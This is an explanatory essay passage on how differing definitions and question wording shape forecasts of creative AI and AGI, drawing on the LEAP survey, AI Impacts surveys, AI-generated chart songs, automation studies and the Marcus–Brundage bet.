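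One remedy is to require a yes from each of two separate panels. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of two false yeses would fall to 0.25%, and the forecast would be about 1.9%, close to her real belief, but the panels would also miss 19% of real cases. The same clever imitation might well fool both panels, too.

### The dispute over three scenarios

One of FRI's questions for its expert panel depends entirely on judgement. Murphy and colleagues wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at that time, choose each one as "best matching" the general level of progress. All three descriptions include creative work.

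| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy human rewriting | 100,000-word novels that mainstream publishers could release after ordinary editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Music | A three-minute song as good as a major label's release | A five-minute song as good as the best that labels release | An album good enough for the Grammy Album of the Year |
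| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of research in days, weeks or months |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a professional's salary for the same time and the AI is about as reliable as professionals were in 2025. In December 2030, FRI will ask the panel, or a similar one, which scenario best matches AI's capabilities. The report originally stated that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

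Even an undisputed answer will reveal little about creative AI. About 40% of the panel are computer scientists, 35% work in policy, 15% in industry and 10% in economics. FRI didn't recruit any of them as critics or musicians, and they don't have to read any novels before voting. They also choose a scenario as a whole, so if AI wrote a Booker-standard novel but made only moderate progress in everything else, most would presumably choose "moderate".

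In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, describing it as "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". She suggested that the lowest option should have been stagnation or small improvements. Respondents given only these three options might have taken the slow one as the least they could reasonably expect. She also pointed out that the report dropped the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

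Murphy replied on the same page that the report should restore those words, but he defended the question. He said "slow" would still be the best match if AI fell short of the slow scenario, and he believed the panelists understood this. He argued that adding scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and said some people had told FRI that the slow scenario had already happened. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to FRI, argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had found it as ambitious as Bouchard did.

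Murphy is right about the logic of "best matching", but it means that the 28% combines people who expect the slow scenario with people who expect almost no progress, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance of stagnation. Tereick's argument is weak, because the figure would also be low if the options had led respondents to expect more progress. Bouchard replied that only a second version of the question, with different options, could show whether the framing had affected the answers. Murphy said that LEAP was testing framing, though he didn't say that the tests covered this question.

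Bouchard's evidence that the slow scenario is too ambitious is less convincing. In a comment on a later post, she put the chance of AI reaching it by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%. She noted that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a "reliable and general household robot" until mid-2032. But the robot in the slow scenario is a much easier target. It only has to make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some modern homes, and it can be slower than most people and need occasional help. The software target looks even closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on METR's software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. The slow scenario requires AI to do only half of the eight-hour freelance software jobs. METR's tasks aren't freelance jobs, but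 0.1% now looks far too low for that part of the scenario.

She also cited a 2023 FRI survey in which the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. Murphy thought this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities rather than with framing in general. The result shows that the form of a question can change answers enormously, but an upward effect of that size is impossible here because an answer of 23% can't rise by more than about four times.

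### A share of votes and a probability

Bouchard's other objection, which turned out to be the most serious, was that FRI had asked for a percentage of panelists and reported it as a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal separated three questions that the report had confused. Respondents had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid". A footnote described their answers as the probability that the panel would choose it, and the main text presented them as the probability that progress would be rapid.

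These can be very different numbers. In titotal's example, someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects the panel to choose "rapid" 90% of the time if progress is rapid and 20% of the time if it isn't. By the formula for P(YES), the chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%

The share of votes can be misleading even if the panel's most common answer is always right. Suppose 60% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 30% would choose it otherwise. Rapid progress has a 23% chance, so "rapid" would have a 23% chance of winning. But its expected share of votes would be 0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × 30%, or about 37%.

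Bouchard argued that if experts predict what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, because volcanologists will all agree about whether it happened. That would be the best answer if FRI scored answers by absolute error. According to titotal, however, FRI uses squared error, which makes the best answer the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the volcano that is 51%, the probability FRI would want. FRI's method therefore works when everyone will agree about the outcome, but fails when they will be divided, which is when a panel is needed.

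It also assumes that respondents understood all this, but at least one, the superforecaster David Mathers, admitted that he took the question to be about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. The question came with more than two pages of scenarios, and titotal suspects that many people lost track of what they were estimating. If so, correcting the report can't recover what they meant.

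FRI corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists "will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario, and made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the survey. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, still defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's votes, whereas in 2030 people may disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also gave the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict what his colleagues will say is useful because it separates his own view from theirs.

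Forecasts need to be scored, which is a good reason to ask how the panel will vote, but the survey can ask the direct question too. In the same survey, FRI asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It never intended to resolve that question, because it considered the matter "inherently subjective", and it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead of accurate forecasts. As titotal replied, Bob's single number doesn't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel. An answer of 50% could come from someone who is unsure about AI and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panel votes at random.

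Karger also complained that critics had made too much of one question, saying that several pieces of evidence support each main finding. titotal agreed that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report. But the scenario results are the only figures the executive summary gives for the finding that experts expect much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, so that finding deserves more caution than the others.

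titotal's remedy is to ask respondents for the probability of each scenario, and then for the probability that each will be the panel's most common answer. A third question could be how many panelists would agree with the respondent if the respondent turned out to be right. A survey about creative AI could do the same, by asking both whether a machine will write a Booker-standard novel by 2030 and whether a named panel will say that it has. A large difference between the two answers would show that the forecaster doubts the judges.

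FRI's spring 2026 survey included a clearer question about AGI. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave 80%. The answer still depends on the judges as well as on the technology. FRI's definition requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote in FRI's summary describes AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A panelist voting in 2040 could reasonably say yes under one description and no under the other.

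## Comparing forecasts made under different definitions

Forecasters will go on using different definitions of "creative" and "AGI", so a reader who finds one forecast of 60% and another of 6% needs a way to tell whether they conflict. The more sceptical forecaster may simply have a harder event in mind. This procedure works for probabilities and, less precisely, for dates:

1. Write out each forecast's definition on the same list of choices that a question writer has to make, such as which systems count, how much human help they may have and who judges the result. Leave a blank where the forecaster didn't say.
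2. Mark which events imply which. Event A implies event B if A can't happen unless B happens too.
3. Check that the stricter event never has the higher probability. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), and the 50% date for A can't be earlier than the 50% date for B.
4. Link the events with P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens.
5. Leave apart any forecasts that nothing links.

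The formula comes from the rule that P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), because when A implies B, "A and B" is the same event as A.

Suppose B is that a major publisher releases a novel written entirely by AI before 2036, and A is that such a novel also wins a major literary prize by then. A forecaster gives B a 60% chance, and gives a prize a 10% chance if B happens. Then

P(A) = 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

Now suppose she also gives a direct forecast of 20% for the prize. Her answers are in the right order, since 20% is less than 60%, but they are inconsistent. Together, the 20% and 60% forecasts imply that P(A | B) is 0.20 / 0.60, or about 33%, and she said 10%. Raising her forecast for B wouldn't make them consistent, because even if B were certain, the prize would have only a 10% chance.

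She may have counted novels from small publishers in her direct forecast. A would then no longer imply B, and the extra 14 points would have to come from the 40% of cases in which no major publisher releases an AI novel. The chance of a prize in those cases would be 0.14 / 0.40, or 35%. That is hard to believe, because she gives a prize only a 10% chance when a major publisher is involved.

She more likely meant 10% for each novel. If major publishers released four, and each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one prize would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the direct forecast should be about 21%. She may also have allowed an editor to rewrite the text in only one of her answers. Asking her would be the quickest way to find out. If the 20% came from someone else, the forecasts may not need to be reconciled, since two people can disagree about prize juries.

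Some forecasts can't be linked because neither outcome implies the other. For example, a novel written by a machine could win a prize without a chip designed by a machine receiving a patent, or the reverse. If one outcome has a 6% chance and the other 50%, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 6%. A more precise estimate requires a forecast of both together.

Checking whether narrower events received lower probabilities than broader ones can expose a problem in a survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports results for three versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Respondents gave a mean probability of 16.2% (median 5%) that future AI advances would cause it, and a mean of 19.4% (median 10%) that people's inability to control future AI systems would cause it. The second probability should have been lower, because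 losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The third version limited the question about AI advances to the next 100 years, and its mean was 14.4%, which is lower than the mean without a time limit, as it should be.

### Best-sellers and hit songs

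Three of the tasks in the first AI Impacts survey, from 2016, involved creative work. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, worded them as follows:

- Write fiction, either a novel or a short story, that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".
- Compose a song that is "good enough to reach the US Top 40", and output all of it as an audio file.
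- Produce a song that is "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist", such as one that experienced listeners would take for Taylor Swift's latest.

Later rounds kept all three. The survey team made minor edits to some task descriptions between 2016 and 2022, then reused them unchanged in 2023.

| Task | 50% date in 2016 | People who answered in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
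| Best-selling fiction | 33 years away (2049) | 27 | Within ten years |
| Top 40 song | 11.4 years away (about 2027) | 38 | Within ten years |
| Song indistinguishable from an artist's | 10.8 years away (about 2027) | 41 | By 2028 |

The forecast date for fiction therefore moved at least 16 years earlier between 2016 and 2023. Most of that change had probably happened by 2022, because the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved by only a year on average between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, with a standard deviation of two years.

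The 2049 date became well known, though it came from 27 machine-learning researchers, and its meaning changed as people repeated it. The researchers estimated when a system could write fiction "good enough" for the best-seller list. The summary of the 2017 paper shortened this to "writing a bestselling book", and the World Economic Forum ran a headline that AI "will write a best-seller by 2049". The headline is about a book that actually sells. Such a book would presumably also meet the survey's "good enough" standard, so if the researchers were right, the 50% date for an actual best-seller should be later than 2049.

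The two song tasks are also related. Taylor Swift's new songs are good enough for the Top 40, so a system whose songs experienced listeners couldn't tell from hers should be able to compose a Top 40 song. The forecast date for the Top 40 song should therefore be no later than the date for the imitation. In 2016 it was about seven months later, but only roughly 40 people answered each question, so a difference that small isn't meaningful. The reasoning also wouldn't apply if the "particular artist" had never had a hit.

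AI-made songs have since reached several charts. In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an act called Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's digital country sales chart. TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart* notes that no human singer is credited and that the act itself doesn't claim to have used AI. A song can appear on this small chart with only about a thousand sales, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026). Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) reports that "Celebrate Me", by an AI artist called IngaRose, led both the US and global iTunes charts in April 2026.

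The closest case to the Top 40 task is "Rubberz", released by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin in June 2026. It peaked at No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) calls it the first AI-generated song on that chart. Treblo, which makes a music generator, released a tool to detect the generator's output. The tool rated the song "very likely" to be Treblo's, and the company says the tool's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000.

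How much of "Rubberz" a person made is still in dispute. The rapper Fenix Flexin insisted in June that he recorded it like all his music, with Auto-Tune and a fake British accent. Complex's *Fenix Flexin Does U-Turn, Says He Did Use AI* and XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’* report that he later said he used AI, but not in the recording process. A human, Telisha Jones, writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, another AI act that has charted, and uses the music generator Suno for the rest. The survey requires the system to "compose" the song and output it whole, but doesn't specify whether a person may supply the lyrics.

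On a strict reading, nobody has yet met the Top 40 task, because the highest position reached so far is 58. But the task only requires a song "good enough to reach" the Top 40, and the gap between 58 and 40 may have more to do with promotion than with the music. "Rubberz" had an established rapper's name on it and months of controversy drawing attention to it. Stereogum's writer called it a "genuinely terrible" pastiche, so it didn't become a hit through universal admiration.

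One hit is also weak evidence of how reliably a system can produce hits. Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026) cites a company document, obtained by Billboard, showing that Suno alone generates 7 million songs a day. That is about 2.6 billion a year, while the survey task requires only one good song.

The best-known evidence on the imitation task is a November 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos. In a blind test, 97% of listeners couldn't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. The imitation task differs from this test because it requires experienced listeners and a song in one artist's style. The 97% also depends on the scoring, since someone guessing at random whether each of three tracks was human would get at least one wrong 87.5% of the time. Some listeners suspected that "Rubberz"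 used AI after hearing short clips before its release, but the song wasn't an attempt at this task because it doesn't sound like the rapper's other work.

There seems to be no similar case for fiction, since no novel that its publisher describes as machine-written appears to have reached the New York Times list. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts preferred passages by fine-tuned models, but they were judging excerpts, and a system that can write a good excerpt might still be unable to sustain a novel.

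| Task | Met in letter by October 2026? | Met in spirit? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 40 song | No, if the song has to chart; "good enough" is arguable | Nearly, though with an unknown amount of human help |
| Song indistinguishable from an artist's | Not shown, for want of a test with experienced listeners | Probably |
| Best-selling fiction | No | Not for whole novels |

The dates forecast in 2016 look about right so far for both songs. For fiction, even the much earlier date forecast in 2023 is still several years away.

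In August 2026, the Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts and required music to be "substantially human made", according to The Straits Times' *Australia bans AI-generated songs from top music charts* (2026). Under the new rules, a recording is AI-generated if AI made all or most of its main creative elements, including lead vocals or key instrumental parts. My Modern Met's *Australia Bans Fully AI-Generated Music From Its Official Song Charts* (2026) reports that ARIA will judge cases individually and that artists can appeal. One hard case is a dance cover of Madonna's human-written "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums, which reached No. 2 on ARIA's chart of Australian singles.

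The official charts for the Middle East and North Africa have adopted similar principles. Khaleej Times' *Should AI-powered songs rank on music charts?* (2026) lists three conditions: a lawful and authorised AI service, a substantially human-made recording and no suspicion of manipulated streams. The three largest record companies want such rules worldwide. An opinion piece, Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), objects that the rules cover only the recording, not AI's part in writing the song.

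A forecast of whether a wholly AI-generated song will top the ARIA chart by 2030 is now a forecast about ARIA's rules, because the chart now excludes such songs. A forecast of 70% made in July and one of 1% made in September could therefore reflect the same view of the technology. Asking whether a song is "good enough to reach" the top of the chart still works under the new rule, since a song can be good enough for a chart that excludes it, but somebody then has to judge what would have happened without the rule.

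### Creativity as a barrier to automation

Economists have made a different kind of forecast, in which creativity helps some jobs survive. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then described every occupation using nine scores from O*NET, a US government database of jobs. Two scores, originality and fine arts, represented "creative intelligence". The other seven covered social skills, dexterity and work in cramped spaces.

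Frey and Osborne used the 70 labels to train a statistical classifier on which scores tended to go with a safe job, then used it to estimate each of the 702 occupations' probability of being automated. They reported that 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 70% of being automated over perhaps a decade or two.

The originality score measures how much a job demands unusual or clever ideas, not whether a machine could have them. The classifier could therefore learn that creativity protects jobs only from the labels, which reflected the judgement of a group of people in the early 2010s. If those people were wrong about what would be hard for machines, the classifier would extend their error to hundreds of other occupations.

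In *Creativity vs. Robots*, a report for the British innovation charity Nesta, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) counted an occupation as creative, roughly, if it involved using imagination or original ideas to make something. They estimated that 21% of US workers were in highly creative occupations, and that 86% of those workers, and 87% of their UK counterparts, were at low or no risk of automation. The earlier study had already used originality and fine arts to help determine which jobs it rated as safe, so these percentages are not an independent test of whether creativity protects jobs.

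Later researchers got very different results, partly because they measured different things. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), writing for the OECD, argued that people with the same job title do different tasks, and that many "automatable" occupations include tasks that are hard to automate. They kept the 70% threshold but used individual workers' descriptions of their own tasks. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated exposure to large language models instead. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality.

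| Study | What the figure describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | US employment in occupations with over 70% probability of automation | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Jobs with over 70% probability of automation, across 21 OECD countries | 9% on average |
| Eloundou and colleagues | US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed | About 19% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed | About 80% |

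The first two figures conflict to some extent, because both studies were about replacing whole jobs and used the same threshold. The exposure figures describe a different event, because they count a writer who uses a chatbot to draft a chapter in half the time as exposed, even though that writer is still employed.

Creative writers show how far apart the two approaches can be. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a probability of automation of about 4%. In the later study, human raters judged roughly two-thirds of the tasks of poets, lyricists and creative writers to be exposed to language models alone. One number is a probability and the other is a share of tasks, so subtracting them would be meaningless. But the events have an order. If software could do all of a writer's work, it could presumably also halve the time a writer spends on most of it, so full automation implies high exposure.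 Let F be full automation and H high exposure. Then

P(F) = P(F | H) × P(H)

Even if H is certain, P(F) could still be 4%, as long as P(F | H) is also 4%. The later study therefore undermines the reason for the earlier number without refuting the number itself. Frey and Osborne expected a job's demand for originality to keep machines away from the work, but language models can speed up many of the tasks involved. Someone who still believes the 4% figure needs another reason for it, such as readers' preference for human authors.

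### The Marcus and Brundage bet

A well-known bet shows that two people can agree on a text and still leave much of it undefined. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, listed ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out their terms. If AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

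At those stakes, Brundage should accept only if he thinks his chance of winning, *x*, satisfies

2,000*x* ≥ 20,000(1 − *x*)

which means *x* has to be at least 20/22, or about 91%. That is only a rough guide to his beliefs, because both men have also pledged to donate the same sums whoever wins, and the result settles only who chooses the charities. The bet's text also warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. An early forecast, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, had 54 participants in January 2025 and gave Brundage 17%. Since everyone was forecasting the same bet, most of the gap between 91% and 17% was presumably about AI, though some of it could have been about the judges.

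Two of the tasks are to write "Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction" and "Oscar-caliber screenplays" with little or no human involvement. Another is to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries. The others include following a film's plot, writing obituaries, producing legal briefs without invented cases and converting mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

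Several choices are settled. The tasks needn't all be done by one system, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Each task should take no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. It has to be technically feasible, but nobody needs to have built a system for it. A panel that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion and as many months as it needs.

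"Caliber" has no definition. A Pulitzer-caliber novel might be one that could win, one that could be a finalist, or one as good as the weakest past winner, which are very different standards. "Books" might mean two or twenty, and it isn't clear whether a system that writes superb novels and mediocre histories would pass. The Oscars honour screenplays of films that have been made, so the judges would have to imagine how an unfilmed script might do. Ten person-weeks of effort is also hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement", unless people spend that time setting up the system rather than writing.

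The two men later clarified some of the other tasks. Obituaries have to match those of the New York Times in length and quality. The mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task and discussed it with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. A note then proposed using 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20. The Pulitzer and Oscar tasks have no comparable test, perhaps because nobody could suggest one.

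The result won't directly answer whether AI can write great books, either. Brundage can win even if AI fails two of the ten tasks. Since only seven tasks don't involve books, screenplays or discoveries, a win for him would imply that AI can do at least one of those three, but not that it can write a Pulitzer-calibre novel. Marcus could win even if AI writes masterpieces, provided it fails three of the other tasks.

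The bet's literary task can be set beside two other forecasts of machine-written fiction.

| Choice | AI Impacts fiction task | Pulitzer task in the bet | Rapid scenario in the LEAP survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Good enough for a best-seller list | "Pulitzer-caliber" | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Cost | Whatever the best-resourced labs can afford | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks | No more than a professional's pay for the same time |
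| Judges | None | A panel with broad discretion | Experts who choose a whole scenario |
| Date | Respondents choose | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |

A novel that meets either prize standard may not become a best-seller, since it can be good enough for a jury but too difficult for most readers. The two prize standards are closer to each other. A system that met the LEAP description at a professional's rate of pay would almost certainly satisfy the fiction half of the bet's task too, so the LEAP event should be less likely by any given deadline. But the two forecasts have deadlines three years apart, so it is unclear which should be higher.

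### A shared dictionary

Forecasts would be much easier to compare if forecasters took their definitions from one place. Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber of Parallel, the group behind the resolution council, created the AI Forecasting Dictionary with forecasters from Metaculus to provide such a shared source. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* argues that forecasting AI will take many questions, and that writing each definition from scratch is too slow. If someone has already spent hours closing a loophole in a term, the next writer should be able to reuse that definition.

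The dictionary's entry for "automatable" is typical. It defines a job as automatable when a machine can outperform the median-skilled employee, after at most six months' training, at no more than 10,000 times what the employee costs. The entry gives lift operator as an example of an automatable job in 2019, and ambulance driver and epidemiologist as jobs that didn't qualify.

This definition has a much higher cost limit than the one in the AI Impacts surveys, where a machine has to do the work more cheaply than people. If an employee costs $50,000 a year, the machine could cost $500 million under the dictionary's definition. An occupation that is automatable in the surveys' sense should therefore also be automatable in the dictionary's sense, so the dictionary's date can't be later. Two forecasters could agree completely about the technology and its price and still give dates for "automation"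 many years apart if they used different definitions.

Each release of the dictionary has a version number, and the last one on its home page is 0.3.0. A forecaster can tag a prediction with the version it relies on and use a "^" to mark any term that departs from the standard meaning. When the editors improve a definition, earlier forecasts keep the definition they were made under.

Parallel's *Open Problems* leaves open whether the dictionary should number the definitions of its biggest terms, such as AGI (AGI.d1, AGI.d2 and so on), or choose one for each. Numbering would suit "creative" better, because anyone who rejected a single definition would either ignore the dictionary or answer a question they thought was wrong. For the hypothetical panel of 90, creative.d1 could mean judging by output, creative.d2 judging by later influence, and creative.d3 requiring felt emotion. The organiser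 would then have published three forecasts of 100%, 40% and 2% instead of a meaningless average of 47%.

Numbering definitions doesn't show how they are related, so each entry should also list which other definitions it implies. Under the panel's definitions, for example, creative.d3 doesn't imply creative.d2, since a poem that a machine writes because of what it feels might not influence anyone. The dictionary also helps only if people use it. It was aimed at forecasters rather than AI researchers generally, and the large surveys have kept their own definitions.

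### Changing a definition between surveys

A survey team that finds a flaw in its definition has to choose between fixing it and keeping its results comparable with earlier ones. Teams running surveys on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have tried both several times.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent expected an even chance of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition, under which machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Machines that met this definition would also meet the earlier one, so the forecast date should be no earlier, and it was later, at 2061. But the two surveys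 asked different people at different times, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh used almost the same definition as the 2016 survey. The median date was 2065 among his robotics experts and 2061 among his AI experts, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016. The slight change in definition can't explain much of these small differences, so Grace and colleagues could reasonably conclude that experts in neighbouring fields held similar views.

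Zhang and colleagues changed the definition again for a survey in late 2019, which they describe in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022). They defined "human-level" machine intelligence as machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This fixes two problems with the earlier wording. "Every task" makes the date depend on the hardest task to automate, and "human workers" could mean average workers or the best ones. The new definition also drops the condition that machines be cheaper.

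All these changes make the event easier to achieve, so the forecast date should have been earlier if opinion hadn't changed. Respondents put the 50% date at 2060, almost the same as the 2061 that respondents gave in 2016. Perhaps researchers had become more pessimistic about the technology, and the easier definition cancelled this out. Or perhaps they read both definitions as "very advanced AI" and hadn't changed their minds. The two dates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

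Zhang and colleagues also asked some of the people from the 2016 survey about high-level machine intelligence again. In this group, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. That fits the idea that opinion had become more pessimistic, but the group was small and the change wasn't statistically significant.

Keeping a flawed definition makes sense when the flaw affects every survey round equally. If the phrase "every task" always adds about ten years to forecasts, the dates will be wrong, but a 13-year drop between rounds will still be informative. AI Impacts has mostly taken this approach. Its 2023 survey repeated every task from 2016, whether or not the team thought AI had already achieved it. But this makes a growing number of answers hard to interpret. Someone who believes AI can already imitate a singer perfectly cannot sensibly say when this will become feasible, and may reinterpret the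 question as asking about something harder.

A survey can keep its definitions but change in other ways. When the 2016 team asked for probabilities at fixed years, it used 10, 25 and 50 years from the time of the survey. In 2023, the HLMI question used 10, 20 and 40 years. Like the choice of format, this seemingly technical change could affect the result.

It is usually best to use both definitions for at least one round and assign them to respondents at random. AI Impacts did this in 2023, when it gave only some respondents the extinction question with a limit of 100 years. The difference between the means, 16.2% and 14.4%, estimates the effect of the new wording, and the old series continues. If half the respondents to a survey gave 2047 under an old definition of creative AI and the other half gave 2040 under a new one, readers could add about seven years to later answers under the new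 definition to make them roughly comparable with past ones.

Such a correction gets less reliable with time. The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor shrank from 104 years to 56 in three rounds, so a correction that was right in 2022 would have been badly wrong by 2024. A team that depends on one should measure it again every few rounds. Splitting the sample in half to test two wordings makes the estimates for each about 1.4 times as uncertain. With 1,714 answers about HLMI in 2023, AI Impacts could easily have accepted that loss of precision. But it would have learned almost nothing from splitting the 27 people who dated the machine-written best-seller in 2016, and would have done better to choose one wording and record it exactly.
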